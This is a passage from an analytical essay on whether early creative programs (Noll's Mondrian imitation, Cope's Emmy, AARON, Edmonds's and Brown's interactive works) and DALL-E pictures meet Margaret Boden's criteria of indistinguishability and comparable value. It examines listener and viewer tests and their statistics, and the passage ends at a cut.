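An obvious reply is that the creativity was Noll's, since he chose the painting, worked out the rules and adjusted them until the result looked right. He took this view himself in 1966, writing that humans had conceived both patterns and that the computer was only a medium under the programmer's control. According to his account on a catalogue page from ZKM, an art centre in Karlsruhe, the US Copyright Office refused to register another of his pictures, *Gaussian-Quadratic* (1963), first because a machine had made it and then because it involved randomness. The office relented when he explained that a program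 had calculated the random numbers. Crediting Noll is reasonable, but it supports the objection, because a program can then meet both criteria when the creativity is someone else's.

Another reply is that one picture proves very little. Noll conceded that he had used only one painting and one output of the program. A hundred judges make it possible to generalise to other people like them, but not to other pictures, and the next output might have looked worse. This is a good reason not to say that the *program* matches Mondrian. But it does not defend Boden's criteria, because their wording sets no minimum number of works, and producing a hundred successful pictures in the same way would not make the procedure any less random.

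The remaining reply is that the picture imitated a known work and so lacked the novelty that creativity requires. In 2023 the critic Jed Perl called such variations "copycat stuff" in *The New York Review of Books*. Noll wrote to the magazine that he had credited Mondrian as his inspiration and that the experiment was to some extent "a crude Turing test". Perl asked in reply whether Noll imagined he had added anything to the Mondrian. Perl has a point, since the picture is a pastiche that arranges the bars in a new way but in Mondrian's style.

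Novelty is not one of Boden's criteria for the test, so anyone who rejects the picture for lacking it is asking for more than she did. Requiring novelty would not exclude random procedures either. For *Gaussian-Quadratic*, Noll's program set the horizontal positions with random numbers and the vertical ones with a quadratic equation, without copying any painting. The result reminded Noll of a Cubist Picasso, but he had not planned the resemblance, which came partly from the program folding back values too large for the plotter. The computer could produce many such patterns, and Noll chose the ones he liked.

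## Emmy, a program that composed in the styles of Bach and Chopin

David Cope, a composer and professor of music at the University of California, Santa Cruz, wrote a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, shortened to EMI and later to Emmy. It produced thousands of pieces in the styles of Bach, Mozart, Chopin and others. Emmy extracted many of its patterns from the scores of the composer it was imitating, whereas Noll worked out the rules for his Mondrian by eye. Emmy was one of the two programs that Boden said had passed her test in a relatively strong form.

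Cope began the project in 1981, when he had composer's block. He wanted software that would write in his own style and provoke him into composing. He recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music* that he would look at the result, say "ah, I wouldn't do that!" and go off and do what he would do. But he couldn't describe his own style precisely enough to program it, so he turned to classical composers. According to Cope's *Experiments in Musical Intelligence*, his first version followed textbook rules for writing several voices at once. Its music was mostly correct but lifeless, and every new style would have needed a new set of rules. He therefore gave the program a database of scores and had it make new pieces from them.

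### How the program recombined scores

The idea had a precedent in eighteenth-century dice games. In one attributed to Mozart, the player throws two dice to choose each of 16 bars from 11 alternatives, which allows 11¹⁶, or about 46 quadrillion, different pieces. The game works because its composer wrote the alternatives to fit together. Mozart didn't write his sonatas that way, and when Cope shuffled single beats from two of them at random, he got "musical gibberish". Cope (1991), in *Recombinant Music*, describes how Emmy avoided this:

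1. The user enters several works by one composer, similar in key and metre.
2. The program searches them for "signatures", short patterns that recur in more than one work, and fixes each signature to its place in the phrase.
3. It breaks up the rest of the music and labels each fragment by its harmonic function. The *tonic*, for example, is the home chord, and the *dominant* is a chord that leads strongly back to it. Fragments with the same function go into a common store.
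4. It takes the sequence of functions from one of the original works as a plan, and fills each position with a fragment of the right kind from the store. The signatures stay where they were.
5. It smooths the joins by moving notes up or down, so that melodies proceed in steps of the size the composer normally used and the parts don't collide.

Step 2 needs some tolerance, because composers vary their own patterns. Cope gives the example of two neighbouring bars in a Mozart sonata. The first has the notes C, C, B, C, E, C sharp, D, and the second has a rest followed by D, C sharp, D, F, D sharp, E. The bars share few notes, but the program compares the distances between successive notes in semitones. These are 0, −1, 1, 4, −3, 1 in the first bar and 0, −1, 1, 3, −2, 1 in the second, with the rest counted as 0. No pair of numbers differs by more than one, so the bars match if the tolerance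 is one semitone. If the tolerance is too small, the program misses real signatures, and if it is too large, it picks up patterns that don't identify the composer. Most of the signatures Cope found lasted at least two beats and came near the ends of phrases.

He borrowed step 4 from programs that build sentences. These programs store phrases by grammatical role, so they can produce several sentences that mean much the same thing. Emmy did this with chords and melodies, and the more music the database held, the more choices it had for each position.

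In *Sounds Like Bach*, Hofstadter reduces Emmy's method to "chop up" and "reassemble", with two constraints. Each voice has to move from note to note much as it does in the source pieces, and each fragment has to come at a similar point in the new piece as it did in its source. He compares this to a jigsaw, where a piece must fit its neighbours and also make sense in the picture. Hofstadter also coined "templagiarism" for the way Emmy borrowed a work's plan of repetition. If Chopin's bars 1 to 4 come back at bar 9, the new mazurka's first four bars do too, although the notes may be entirely different.

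Cope made some of the musical decisions himself. For the Mozart movement he published in 1991, he prescribed where phrases would repeat and where they would contrast. In *Facing the Music*, Cope (1999) says that he also usually rejected passages that resembled the originals too closely. He concluded by elimination that he was the composer of the results, since the dead composers hadn't written these pieces and the program did nothing without human prompting and followed its programmer's instructions. Audiences were therefore judging the joint work of a program, the man who selected its output and the composers whose scores it had cut up.

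### Hofstadter's change of mind

Hofstadter had written in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that composing programs would produce no new kinds of beauty for a long time. He thought a machine would have to make its own way through the world, and know joy and loneliness, before it could write music like Chopin's or Bach's. He called the suggestion that a cheap mass-produced music box might soon do it a "grotesque and shameful misestimation of the depth of the human spirit".

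In the spring of 1995, Hofstadter came across one of Emmy's mazurkas in a book by Cope. (A mazurka is a Polish dance that Chopin turned into a form of piano piece.) He had played Chopin's fifty or sixty mazurkas dozens of times and was sure nobody could fool him with a fake. He sight-read Emmy's several times "with mounting confusion and surprise". It had a few small glitches, but it sounded nostalgic and a little Polish, it seemed to express something, and he noticed no plagiarism. In *The Surprising Prowess of an Automated Music Composer*, he adds that he would easily have believed it was by a graduate student who loved Chopin, but might not have accepted it as a newly discovered work by Chopin. Because he could have taken it for a human's work, the piece meets Boden's indistinguishability criterion.

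Hofstadter lost his confidence that moving music must come from someone who has lived and suffered, though he did not conclude that the program had feelings. Emmy's design had not struck him as especially new or promising, and he says he would have paid it little attention if he had only read about it. Once he had heard the music, the design's simplicity upset him. If such a simple design could produce pieces that moved him as Chopin's did, then perhaps Chopin, music, or the human mind was shallower than he had believed. He wrote that he had reached no clear resolution.

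He told Johnson (1997), in an interview for the *New York Times* report *Silicon Bach*, that three seconds of Emmy sounded like Bach, but that after twenty or thirty seconds it stopped making sense, like random lines from a Keats sonnet. This is plausible because Emmy's method controls each join closely but controls the direction of the whole piece only through a borrowed plan. He also took comfort in Emmy having no style of its own and depending on composers who did.

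### Votes in lecture halls

When he toured with Emmy, Hofstadter usually had someone at his lectures play a few short two-voice pieces, told the audience that at least one was by Bach and at least one by Emmy, and asked for a vote. About two-thirds of the listeners typically picked out the real Bach, and those who got it wrong were not always the less sophisticated ones.

Whether that counts as a pass depends on the standard. If 100 people each chose between two pieces, 67 correct answers would be more than three standard errors above the chance level of 50, so the audience could hear some difference. But Turing's forecast allowed up to 70 per cent correct identifications, and the audience's score was just under that limit.

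Trained musicians sometimes did worse. In 1999, according to Metanexus' *Is Music Dead?*, Hofstadter gave a lecture at the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, that included one mazurka by Chopin and one by Emmy. He reports that nearly all the composition and music-theory staff mistook each for the other. Kala Pierson, a student who had made the same mistake, described a "collective gasp" when Hofstadter gave the answer.

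The best-known contest took place at the University of Oregon in October 1997. Steve Larson, who taught music theory there, wrote a two-part invention (a short keyboard piece for two voices) in Bach's style. His wife, the pianist Winifred Kerner, played it alongside one by Bach and one by Emmy, with Hofstadter presiding. Johnson reports that the audience took Larson's piece for the computer's and Emmy's for genuine Bach. Larson found it "very disconcerting" that a program could dupe people, but the verdict on his own piece is just as informative, because it shows that his music fitted the listeners' idea of computer music better than Emmy's did.

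Cope also held a vote at one talk, where he played an Emmy piece, a human imitation and a real Bach, and asked the audience which was the Bach. Seven people chose the human imitation, ten chose Emmy and ten chose Bach. The share who chose correctly, 37 per cent, is close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing, but 27 people are too few to rule out that listeners had considerable ability to recognise the Bach. In 1992 he tried out Emmy's Mozart on some 2,000 visitors to an AI conference. MIT OpenCourseWare quotes him as saying that the exercise had "absolutely no scientific value" but suggested that machine-composed music had "some stylistic validity".

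All of these are anecdotes, including the ones with numbers. The organisers chose which pieces to play, so they could have paired a strong Emmy piece with an untypical one by Bach or Chopin. Each vote covered a few pieces at most. People who vote by raising their hands can see how their neighbours vote. In Oregon the pianist was married to one of the contestants and presumably knew which piece was his, so her playing might have given it away or, if she was careful, disguised it. The Eastman result is still impressive because the people fooled were specialists, but a single pair of mazurkas can't show how often Emmy would fool them.

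### A controlled test of the mazurkas

Researchers building a rival program eventually tested Emmy in a proper experiment, to see how close they had come. They played 32 piano excerpts, each about 15 bars long, to 16 concertgoers and 16 people with postgraduate training and an interest in nineteenth-century music. Six excerpts came from mazurkas by Chopin, six from other human pieces, six from Emmy's mazurkas and fourteen from the new programs. A synthesised piano played them all in strict time, so that no excerpt was helped by a performer, and each judge heard them in a different random order. The judges rated each excerpt from 1 to 7 for how well it succeeded as a Chopin mazurka, and classified it as Chopin's, another human's or a computer's.

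Emmy's ratings for style did not differ significantly from Chopin's and were significantly higher than those of the rival programs. No more than a quarter of the judges classified any one of its six excerpts as a computer's. This wasn't simply inattention, because over the whole set 15 of the 16 experts and 8 of the 16 concertgoers sorted the excerpts better than guessing would explain.

This is the best evidence that Emmy's work met the indistinguishability criterion, though it has limits. As in Noll's experiment, a non-significant difference is weak evidence of equality. Emmy's six pieces came from a set that Cope had published, whereas the researchers used the first passage their own programs completed successfully. Fifteen bars is also too short to test Hofstadter's complaint that the music loses direction.

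The same researchers compared one of Emmy's mazurkas with Chopin's scores and found extensive copying. The piece shares many notes with one of his mazurkas, and two of its bars are identical to two bars of another, the Mazurka in F minor, Op. 7 No. 3. Cope had told the Computer History Museum that Emmy wrote in a composer's style without replicating any piece exactly, which can be true even if it copied individual bars. Hofstadter, who knew the mazurkas as well as almost anyone, said that he often couldn't trace Emmy's fragments to their sources. Listeners who can't recognise a copied bar will credit Emmy with Chopin's work, much as readers would credit a machine that prints stored poems with writing them. Emmy's case is less extreme because most of its output rearranged its material, but a listening test can't measure how much.

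There is less evidence on Boden's criterion of comparable value. The judges also rated how likely they would be to add each piece to their collections, but the main comparison between Emmy and Chopin concerned style, and a piece can be a convincing mazurka without being a good one. The critic Jim Aikin, whom Cope quotes, thought an Emmy tape was recognisably Mozartean but also "bad Mozart". Cope told Johnson that real Bach was better, and that Emmy's music was beautiful but perhaps not profound. Even Emmy's greatest admirers did not claim that it equalled Bach, though Boden's criterion does not require this.

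### Listeners who refused the music

Some people wouldn't judge the music at all. In 1989 a local reviewer wrote about an Emmy concert two weeks before it took place, admitting that he had never heard any of the program's output and never wanted to. Cope also describes playing pieces to people who assumed a human had written them. They were moved, and talked about what the composer had been trying to say. When he told them that the composer was a machine, they would no longer admit to having been moved. Only Cope reports these conversations, and he had an interest in the outcome, but later controlled experiments have measured how people's responses change when they are told that a machine composed the music.

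In the mazurka experiment, too, judges who mistook a genuine Chopin excerpt for a computer's gave it lower marks for style than judges who did not. The ratings alone don't show whether the first group was prejudiced against computers or disliked the excerpt first and therefore attributed it to a computer.

Cope's trouble with record companies is harder to interpret. One told him that Emmy's music was classical, not contemporary, because of the styles it imitated. Classical labels said it couldn't be classical because it was new. A cooperative of computer-music composers then rejected it because it didn't sound like computer music. Cope saw these responses as ways to avoid listening. But a label for new music might well have turned down a human composer's imitation Mozart too, and the computer musicians rejected Emmy for sounding too human.

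Cope found critics just as hard to satisfy over performance. When musicians played a piece well, one critic gave them the credit. When he released a recording played by a computer-controlled piano, so that people could hear exactly what the program had written, another complained that it lacked human expression.

By 1999 Emmy had produced more than 6,000 works and could produce another at the push of a button. In 2005 Cope destroyed the database of scores so that there would be no more. He had come to think that people would not take the music seriously while the supply was unlimited, since a dead composer's works are precious partly because there are only so many of them. *David Cope and Emily* (2010), reprinted from *The Observer*, puts the end of Emmy about a year earlier and says that he kept 11,000 pieces.

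Destroying the database did not change any of those 11,000 pieces. If it made people value them more, the value they saw depended partly on scarcity, which no blind test of a single piece would detect. Boden's phrase "seen as having as much aesthetic value" allows for this effect and the opposite one, in which people value a piece less because the program can easily produce another.

### The pastiche objection

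Pease and Colton's complaint that Turing-style tests encourage pastiche applies to Emmy. A test that asks listeners which piece is by Bach rewards the piece most like Bach, even if its style was taken from him, as Emmy's was. Cope complained, in Emmy's defence, that some critics judged it only on whether it matched the composer it imitated and never on whether the music was good. He answered the charge of pastiche by saying that composers have quoted themselves and one another for centuries.

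The music researchers Pearce and Wiggins offered a more systematic defence of such tests in *Towards a Framework for the Evaluation of Machine Compositions* (2001). They wanted claims about composing programs to be refutable. A researcher first states what the program is meant to do, such as write music in a given genre, and then plays listeners a mix of its pieces and human pieces from that genre. If the listeners can tell them apart better than chance, the claim is false. Pearce and Wiggins called this a discrimination test and distinguished it from Turing's because the listeners don't interact with the composer. They considered working within a style a real creative task, which in Boden's terms is exploratory creativity.

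Ordinary musical practice supports them. Music students write fugues and string quartets in the manner of earlier composers, and examiners mark some higher than others. Prokofiev modelled his first symphony on Haydn. One of the other human pieces in the mazurka experiment was by Clara Schumann, who wrote it after getting to know Chopin's mazurkas. The experts rated it more successful as a Chopin mazurka than any of the six by Chopin, but nobody concludes from this that she was merely copying.

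This is a good answer to anyone who says that pastiche can never be creative, but it doesn't establish that Emmy's was. We credit Clara Schumann because we assume that she understood the style, tried things out and kept what worked. Emmy followed another work's sequence of chords and filled it with fragments of the right type, and Cope threw out the results he didn't like. Either process could produce an equally good mazurka, and the discrimination test would give both the same score. The test also can't assess a program meant to do something new, since there would be no human pieces of that kind to mix with its own.

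### The listener as critic

In *The Interrogator as Critic* (2009), the composer Christopher Ariza accepted that listening tests can reveal how people respond to music. He denied that they are Turing tests, because the listener gives an opinion of a finished piece instead of asking questions as Turing's interrogator does. The listener is therefore acting as a critic, as the title suggests, and the results mostly record that criticism.

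The difference matters because critics' expectations affect their judgments. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, which follow the same line of argument, say that people have aesthetic expectations of both human and computer music, and question whether success with listeners is any sign that a system is well designed. The Oregon audience expected a computer to write simple, tidy music, so it picked Larson's piece as the computer's. The Eastman staff presumably had some idea of what a program would get wrong in a mazurka, and it misled them. An audience with different ideas about computers could have reversed either verdict on the same program.

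Ariza's argument counts against anyone who cites these votes as evidence that Emmy could think. Cope did not present his tests as Turing tests. Pearce and Wiggins can also accept most of Ariza's argument, since they only wanted to know whether a program had met a stated musical aim, and a listener's opinion is reasonable evidence of that. The argument applies more strongly to Boden, because she used Turing's name. The mazurka experiment supports her claim that people could not reliably pick out the program's work, at least in short excerpts, but none of the listeners could ask Emmy why it had ended a phrase as it did.

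## AARON and two interactive works shown in public

Boden counted three visual works as passing, chiefly because galleries showed them and the public liked them, which is evidence for her comparable-value criterion. They were AARON, a drawing and painting program that the British artist Harold Cohen developed from the late 1960s until he died in 2016; a display of changing coloured stripes by Ernest Edmonds; and Richard Brown's Mimetic Starfish, a projected creature that reacted to visitors. Emmy's audiences often voted on which piece the machine had composed, but nobody asked viewers of these works a similar question.

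### How AARON drew

Cohen was already a successful abstract painter when he took up computers, and had represented the United Kingdom at the Venice Biennale in 1966. Boden (1996), in *Artificial Genius*, quotes him as saying that he first thought of the program as an assistant that would do "the earthly instantiation" after he had thought up "the heavenly paradigm". According to Futility Closet's *Turing’s Paintbrush* (2015), he wrote AARON to find out the minimum conditions for a set of marks to function as an image.

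AARON's early rules did not mention people or objects. They dealt with things like whether a shape was open or closed, what lay inside it, and how much empty space was left on the sheet. The philosopher David Carrier, quoted by Futility Closet, wrote that most viewers still found recognisable shapes in AARON's work. He discussed a drawing that appears to contain human figures, although the program had used only its usual twenty or thirty rules, none of which referred to human figures. This was a good answer to Cohen's question, but it means that the viewers supplied some of what they admired.

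In the 1980s Cohen gave AARON rules specifically for drawing people and plants. The rules listed the parts of the body, how large each could be and how far each joint could bend. To draw a person, the program chose a balanced pose, laid out a rough skeleton and drew an outline around it. Because ink can't be erased, it drew the nearest figures first, then interrupted the lines of anything further back wherever a nearer figure was in the way. Similar rules described how plants branch and grow.

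Where the rules left a choice open, such as the size of a figure or the angle of an arm, AARON picked at random within set limits. So no two drawings were the same, though all were recognisably in one style. Noll's program for imitating Mondrian also used random numbers, but it placed each bar without regard to the others. AARON kept a record of what it had drawn, and its later choices depended on it.

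In *The Creative Mind*, Boden pointed out that AARON could not draw a one-armed acrobat. It could hide an arm behind another figure, but its rules gave every body two arms, and it could not drop that rule. AARON could therefore explore the conceptual space that Cohen had built but could not transform it, and its style changed only when Cohen rewrote the program.

### The hand-drawn line

AARON's lines wobbled as if drawn freehand, and Hofstadter suspected that this wobble explained much of the artistic insight people saw in its pictures. Cohen's program produced the wobble by setting off towards a target, checking as it went how far it had strayed, and correcting its course, which is roughly how a person draws. It did not calculate a smooth curve and then roughen it.

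But viewers can't see any of this in the finished drawing. Random jitter of about the right size might have pleased them just as much, so Hofstadter's suspicion about why people liked the drawings could be right even though the wobble wasn't faked. One could test this by redrawing a set of AARON's pictures with perfectly smooth lines and seeing how far people's ratings fell. The wobble is less likely to explain the success of the later work, which people admired largely for its colour.

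### How AARON coloured

For years Cohen coloured AARON's drawings by hand. Colour was hard to program because painters adjust each colour after seeing it beside the others, and AARON could not see. Cohen solved this by having the program work out its colours in advance. Its rules prioritised the lightness of each area, since differences in lightness keep the shapes readable whatever their hues.

A later version of AARON applied the paint itself, using rounded pads of half a dozen sizes, and the program later made subtly multicoloured prints. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a "world-class" one, and admitted that he would not have had the courage to use some of its colour schemes. In 2009 Boden concluded that the program was presumably H-creative. She compared it to Arthur Samuel's 1950s draughts program, which learned to beat him.

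The comparison is too generous to AARON. The rules of draughts decide who has won, whereas AARON's victory over Cohen rested on Cohen's opinion. He was well qualified to judge and ranked his own colouring second, but he was also praising a program he had written. Samuel's program also improved by playing, while AARON's colouring improved because Cohen found better rules for it.

Boden used the example mainly to answer the claim that a computer can do only what its program tells it to do. She argued that if Cohen could have told AARON explicitly what to do, its prints would not have surpassed his own. Her argument is right to the extent that Cohen did not choose the individual colour schemes and could not have predicted them. But the maker of a kaleidoscope cannot predict its patterns either, and we do not give the kaleidoscope credit for them.

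AARON has a better claim to its pictures than Emmy has to its mazurkas in one respect, because Emmy cut up other composers' scores, while AARON had no store of other people's drawings to copy from. Cohen also "tweaks no knobs" while AARON is running, as Boden put it. He therefore gave no help during the drawing, but he did choose which of AARON's many pictures to exhibit.

### Edmonds's stripes in Washington

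Boden relied heavily on a work shown in Washington, D.C. in 2007. By her account, a gallery's curators chose an interactive program by Edmonds to run alongside paintings by Mark Rothko, Clyfford Still and Kenneth Noland in an exhibition for the fiftieth anniversary of the "ColorField" painters. These were American abstract artists who filled large canvases with areas of flat colour. Pease and Colton describe the work as vertical stripes whose colours changed continually. The audience partly determined the colours, in ways it could not predict, and the program ruled out certain combinations.

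Pease and Colton credit the work to "Boden and Edmunds", which seems to be a mistake, because Boden wrote with Edmonds but did not make the art with him. *What is generative art?* (Boden and Edmonds, 2009) sorted computer art into categories and asked whether the creativity lies in the same place in each. Pease and Colton probably assumed that Boden and Edmonds had also made the stripes together.

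However, there was a second artist, the musician Mark Fell. Kunstuni Linz's *Colorfield Variations* lists a live audio-visual performance by Edmonds and Fell at the Corcoran Gallery of Art in Washington in 2007, and 3particles' *Colorfield Variations* also names them as a pair. In their statement for an earlier joint piece, which SIGGRAPH's *Broadway One* reproduces, they wrote that sound and image are most interesting when they carry equal weight. If they followed the same principle in Washington, a description of the stripes alone is incomplete, because the sound was equally important.

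These details also weaken the comparison with Rothko. The Corcoran performance belonged to ColorField Remix, which Kreeger Museum's *Gene Davis* describes as a citywide project that ran through the spring and summer. It was one evening in a series of experimental media. Another evening took place in the gallery's auditorium, and DCist reported that the works in the series were inspired by Color Field artists or reinterpreted them. Kunstuni Linz mentions no paintings at the event. Edmonds may have shown the program on another occasion in a room with a Rothko, as Boden's account suggests. But if she meant the Corcoran performance, "alongside" means in the same festival.

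### A starfish in the Millennium Dome

The Mimetic Starfish was on show throughout 2000 in the Mind Zone of the Millennium Dome, Britain's huge exhibition in London to mark the year. A ceiling projector cast an image of a large multicoloured starfish onto a table, so that the creature seemed trapped inside the table. According to Digital Art Archive, it slowly stretched a tentacle towards a gently moving hand and shrank back if the gesture was too strong. It also responded to sound, and froze if someone shouted or thumped the table.

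Sensors around the table fed a neural network (a program made of many simple connected units), which generated the image. Boden calls this network "self-equilibrating", meaning it settles back into balance after a disturbance, which here came from the visitors. The artists did not have to draw each reaction beforehand, which is presumably part of why the movements looked natural.

Brown wanted to make people ask whether the starfish was alive. Anscombe (2014), in *So life-like it's virtually alive*, quotes him as saying that people thought it was alive and aware of them. This resembles a Turing test, but for life rather than creativity. Visitors who were fooled mistook a projection for an animal, whereas Boden's indistinguishability criterion requires people to mistake a program's art for a person's. It is hard to say what the human equivalent of the Starfish would be, since nobody could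 make a projection respond like this without a computer or something similar.

### What an exhibition proves

The Corcoran's organisers knew that Edmonds's work was produced by a program, and the Tate Gallery knew about the computer when it gave Cohen an exhibition of AARON's drawings in 1983. These shows therefore did not test whether people could distinguish the works from human art. Edmonds's work moved and responded, so viewers could immediately tell it from a painting, though a single frame of its stripes might well pass for one. Gene Davis, one of the artists whom Washington celebrated that summer, was known for painting stripes.

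The curators' knowledge strengthens the evidence of value. Boden says in *Authenticity and Computer Art* that people very commonly refuse to accept computer art in principle because they think it lacks authenticity. A curator who shows it anyway has overcome that prejudice or never had it. An exhibition also costs money and takes up space, so it is a more serious commitment than a high mark on a questionnaire.

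It is harder to tell from a curator's choice whether a work has *comparable* value, because curators choose works for many reasons. The organizers of the Washington series wanted responses to Color Field painting, and Edmonds was an obvious person to ask. Goldsmiths' *Ernest Edmonds* places his art in the context of that movement. An invitation to reinterpret Rothko does not imply that the result is as good as Rothko's paintings. Boden was also not a disinterested judge of this case, since she and Edmonds wrote about computer art together.

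Cohen's reputation complicates the evidence for AARON. He had exhibited in leading galleries before he began programming, so the Tate was also showing the latest work of an established painter when it exhibited the drawings. An unknown engineer with an identical program might have found it much harder to have the drawings shown there. The comparable-value criterion allows for this, but people may have valued the drawings partly because of Cohen's career.

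The best-known praise for the Starfish came from a journalist at *The Times*, who called it "the best bit of the entire dome". That compares it only with other attractions in the Dome, which got bad press and was not an art gallery. A better sign of its value is that people kept exhibiting it. According to Anscombe, a Brazilian biennial showed it in 2012, when responsive projections were no longer much of a novelty. It was shown again in Nottingham in 2014, though the exhibition was for former students of the art school there, including Brown.

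Boden expected that some people might find the Starfish beautiful, and intriguing for a while, but still call it a decorative gimmick. She declined to define art in reply and pointed to the curators in Washington, who had accepted a computer work. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who says that no computer work can be art, but it doesn't help the Starfish much, because whether a work is a gimmick depends on the work itself.

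AARON has the strongest claim of the three to have met the comparable-value criterion. Museums in several countries showed its pictures over decades, through several changes of style. Boden's wording requires only as much value as a work by "a human being", and many artists with respectable careers never have a show at the Tate. The Starfish probably met the criterion too, at least as a popular attraction. The case for Edmonds's stripes is weaker than Boden suggested, because it depends on how close they came to the Rothkos and on what the organisers meant by including them.

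### Who gets the credit

Pease and Colton objected that the Starfish's human makers, whom they name as Brown, Jonathan Mackenzie and Gavin Baily, had done all the creative work. They granted that the software was somewhat unpredictable, but it neither produced aesthetic considerations of its own nor applied any.

Boden had already conceded most of this. In 2009 she distinguished generative art, in which the artist writes a program and leaves it to run, from interactive art, in which outside events affect the program as it runs. People are especially likely to credit the program with creativity in generative art, for which AARON was her leading visual example. In interactive art they give some or all of the credit to the programmer or the participants. She added that an interactive program is designed to produce attractive or interesting results "in noncreative ways", not to be creative or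 even to appear so.

A pass by AARON is therefore at least some evidence that a program can appear creative, the subject of Boden's second Lovelace question, but by her own description a pass by the Starfish is not. The objection is a good reason not to call her criteria a test of creativity, but it does not show that she was wrong about the Starfish.

Boden did not apply the distinction consistently. Pease and Colton report that she left out the evolutionary art of Karl Sims and William Latham because it was much more interactive. Sims's program shows twelve images, a person picks one or two, and the program randomly changes their code to produce the next twelve. It is odd to exclude this but include the Starfish, which also depends on its visitors. Perhaps the difference is that Sims's visitors also judge the images, since they decide which ones survive. But his program does more of the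 inventing than the Starfish does, and Boden thought that much of the creativity in evolutionary art might belong to the program.

Even AARON falls short of Colton's standard. According to MIT Technology Review, he holds that a creative program must behave in ways that are skilful, appreciative and imaginative. AARON was plainly skilful. It is harder to call it appreciative, because it could not look at a finished picture and judge it poor, and its imagination was limited to bodies with two arms. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum disagreed, and told WNYC that a creative act is "a behavior that you observe". On his view, AARON's pictures are enough to show that it was creative, however it made them.

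Cohen said in the 1990s that he would not call AARON creative until it did things that were not a direct result of what he had put into it. He did not think that following rules disqualified it, as he told WNYC that most artists follow rules somebody taught them and that "nobody really invents art from scratch". He could consistently call AARON a better colourist than himself, because a program can surpass its author at a skill the author gave it.

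By 2010 Cohen had come to believe the creativity lay in his dialogue with the program. He would study AARON's output, see something he wanted to change or pursue, and rewrite the code. This view fits the history of the work better than crediting either one alone. AARON can still make new pictures, and the Whitney Museum in New York ran it for visitors in 2024, but its style has not developed since he died.

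## A 2025 study that applied both criteria to AI pictures

The galleries that showed AARON's drawings did not ask visitors to pick out the machine's work. Gajewska asked one group of people both of Boden's questions about pictures from text-to-image models, which generate images from written prompts. She concluded that current AI systems can satisfy both criteria. But her results suggest that they fail the first when people can compare an AI picture with a human one, and she used too few pictures to settle whether they meet the second.

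### What the students saw

The judges were 46 Polish master's students of cognitive science or computer science, who knew the aims of the study. They rated four pictures, two by AI and two by human artists, from 1 (strong dislike) to 5 (strong liking). They also looked at five pairs of pictures, each with one by AI and one by a human, and chose the picture in each pair that they thought AI had made. Finally, they saw three pictures one at a time and said whether they thought AI had generated each. All but one of the AI pictures came from DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022. Gajewska chose each AI picture first and then looked for a human picture with similar style and content.

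| Shown | AI picture | Human picture | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a pair | Shiba inu dressed as an astronaut | *Cat* by Léa Roche | 50.0% |
| As a pair | Dog smoking a cigar in the bath | *Labradoodle* by Lee Ann Shepard | 80.4% |
| As a pair | Reworking of *The Kiss* | *The Kiss* by Gustav Klimt | 93.5% |
| As a pair | Donald Trump | Donald Trump in drag, by Alfredo Rodriguez | 87.0% |
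| As a pair | Astronaut riding a horse | Space painting by Alan Bean | 65.2% |
| Singly | Teddy bears as mad scientists | None | 67.4% |
| Singly | Melancholy puppy in a diner | None | 21.7% |
| Singly | None | *Slow and steady* by Mike Winkelmann | 50.0% |

### The pairs

The students were right in 75.2 per cent of the pair judgements, well above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Gajewska accepted that they could tell the pictures apart in this format. But she added that the machine had deceived judges at least 30 per cent of the time in both formats, as Turing forecast. The deception rate in the pairs was only 24.8 per cent, and it was below 20 per cent in three of the five. Her claim relies on a test that found no significant difference between 75.2 and 70 per cent, which can't show that the deception rate reached 30 per cent.

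The pair that included *The Kiss* was an unfair test, because the painting is among the best-known in the world and a student who recognised it didn't need to look for signs of AI. Leaving that pair out lowers the average to about 71 per cent, which is still well above chance.

Only the shiba inu pair came out at exactly 50 per cent, and the students' written reasons suggest that they weren't simply guessing. Some found the combination of a dog and an astronaut chaotic and attributed it to AI, while others found it creative and attributed it to a person.

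### The single pictures

The students judged single pictures correctly 46.4 per cent of the time, which Gajewska treated as no better than guessing, but that figure averages opposite results. Two-thirds of the students recognised the teddy bears as AI work, while 78 per cent thought a human had made the puppy, whose prompt asked for the style of the painter Edward Hopper. As with Noll's Mondrian, a picture that misleads most of its judges is different from one that leaves them guessing. Only Winkelmann's picture, which was made by a person, split the students evenly.

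This part of the study also included only one human picture. Half the students called it AI, compared with an average of 45 per cent for the two AI pictures. One human example is too few to tell whether the students could not see a difference or Winkelmann's picture happened to look unusually artificial.

Gajewska suggested that pairs are easier because a judge can look for the "less ideal" picture of the two. This is plausible, and many students did explain their choices by comparing the two pictures. Statistical theory also predicts some advantage for pairs. If each picture gives a judge a noisy impression of how machine-made it looks, a judge who sees one picture has to compare that impression with a fixed threshold, while a judge who sees two can compare the impressions with each other, which is easier. In the standard model, if a share *p* of pair judgements is correct, an unbiased judge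 of single pictures should be right with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

For *p* = 75.2 per cent, the formula gives about 68 per cent. The students scored 46.4 per cent, so the change of format probably explains only a small part of the drop. Gajewska used different pictures in the two formats, and the puppy picture alone lowered the single-picture average a lot. To measure the effect of the format, she would have had to show the same pictures in both formats to different people.

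### Four pictures and their ratings

The AI pictures received an average rating of 3.3 and the human ones 3.2 (*p* = 0.53). Gajewska took this to confirm that the two were comparable in aesthetic value. The highest rating, 3.9, went to the AI picture *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. Winkelmann's *Surrounded by color* received 3.4.

Her table gives 3.0 for the remaining AI picture, a dinosaur party, and 2.7 for the remaining human one, a seventeenth-century interior by Willem van Haecht. Those scores would make the averages 3.45 for the AI pictures and 3.05 for the human ones. Exchanging the two scores produces the published averages exactly and fits her significance tests better, so they were probably swapped in the table. If so, one AI picture was the best-liked of the four and the other was the least-liked.

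A non-significant difference is not evidence of equality, but the main problem here is the small number of pictures rather than judges. Her figures imply a 90 per cent confidence interval from roughly 0.2 points in favour of the human pictures to 0.5 points in favour of the AI ones. For these four pictures, that is fairly good evidence that the AI work was not liked much less. But generalising to other pictures means treating these four as a sample of two from each side. The margin then grows to nearly two points in either direction, on a scale only four points long, so a different dinosaur picture could have reversed the result.

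### How much of the favourite was human work

Gajewska credited *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* to Gigapixel AI, but that is a program for enlarging images. The picture's maker, Jason Allen, generated it in 2022 with another text-to-image model, Midjourney, and it won a state art competition. Allen later sued the American government for refusing to register the copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out how Allen said he had made it:

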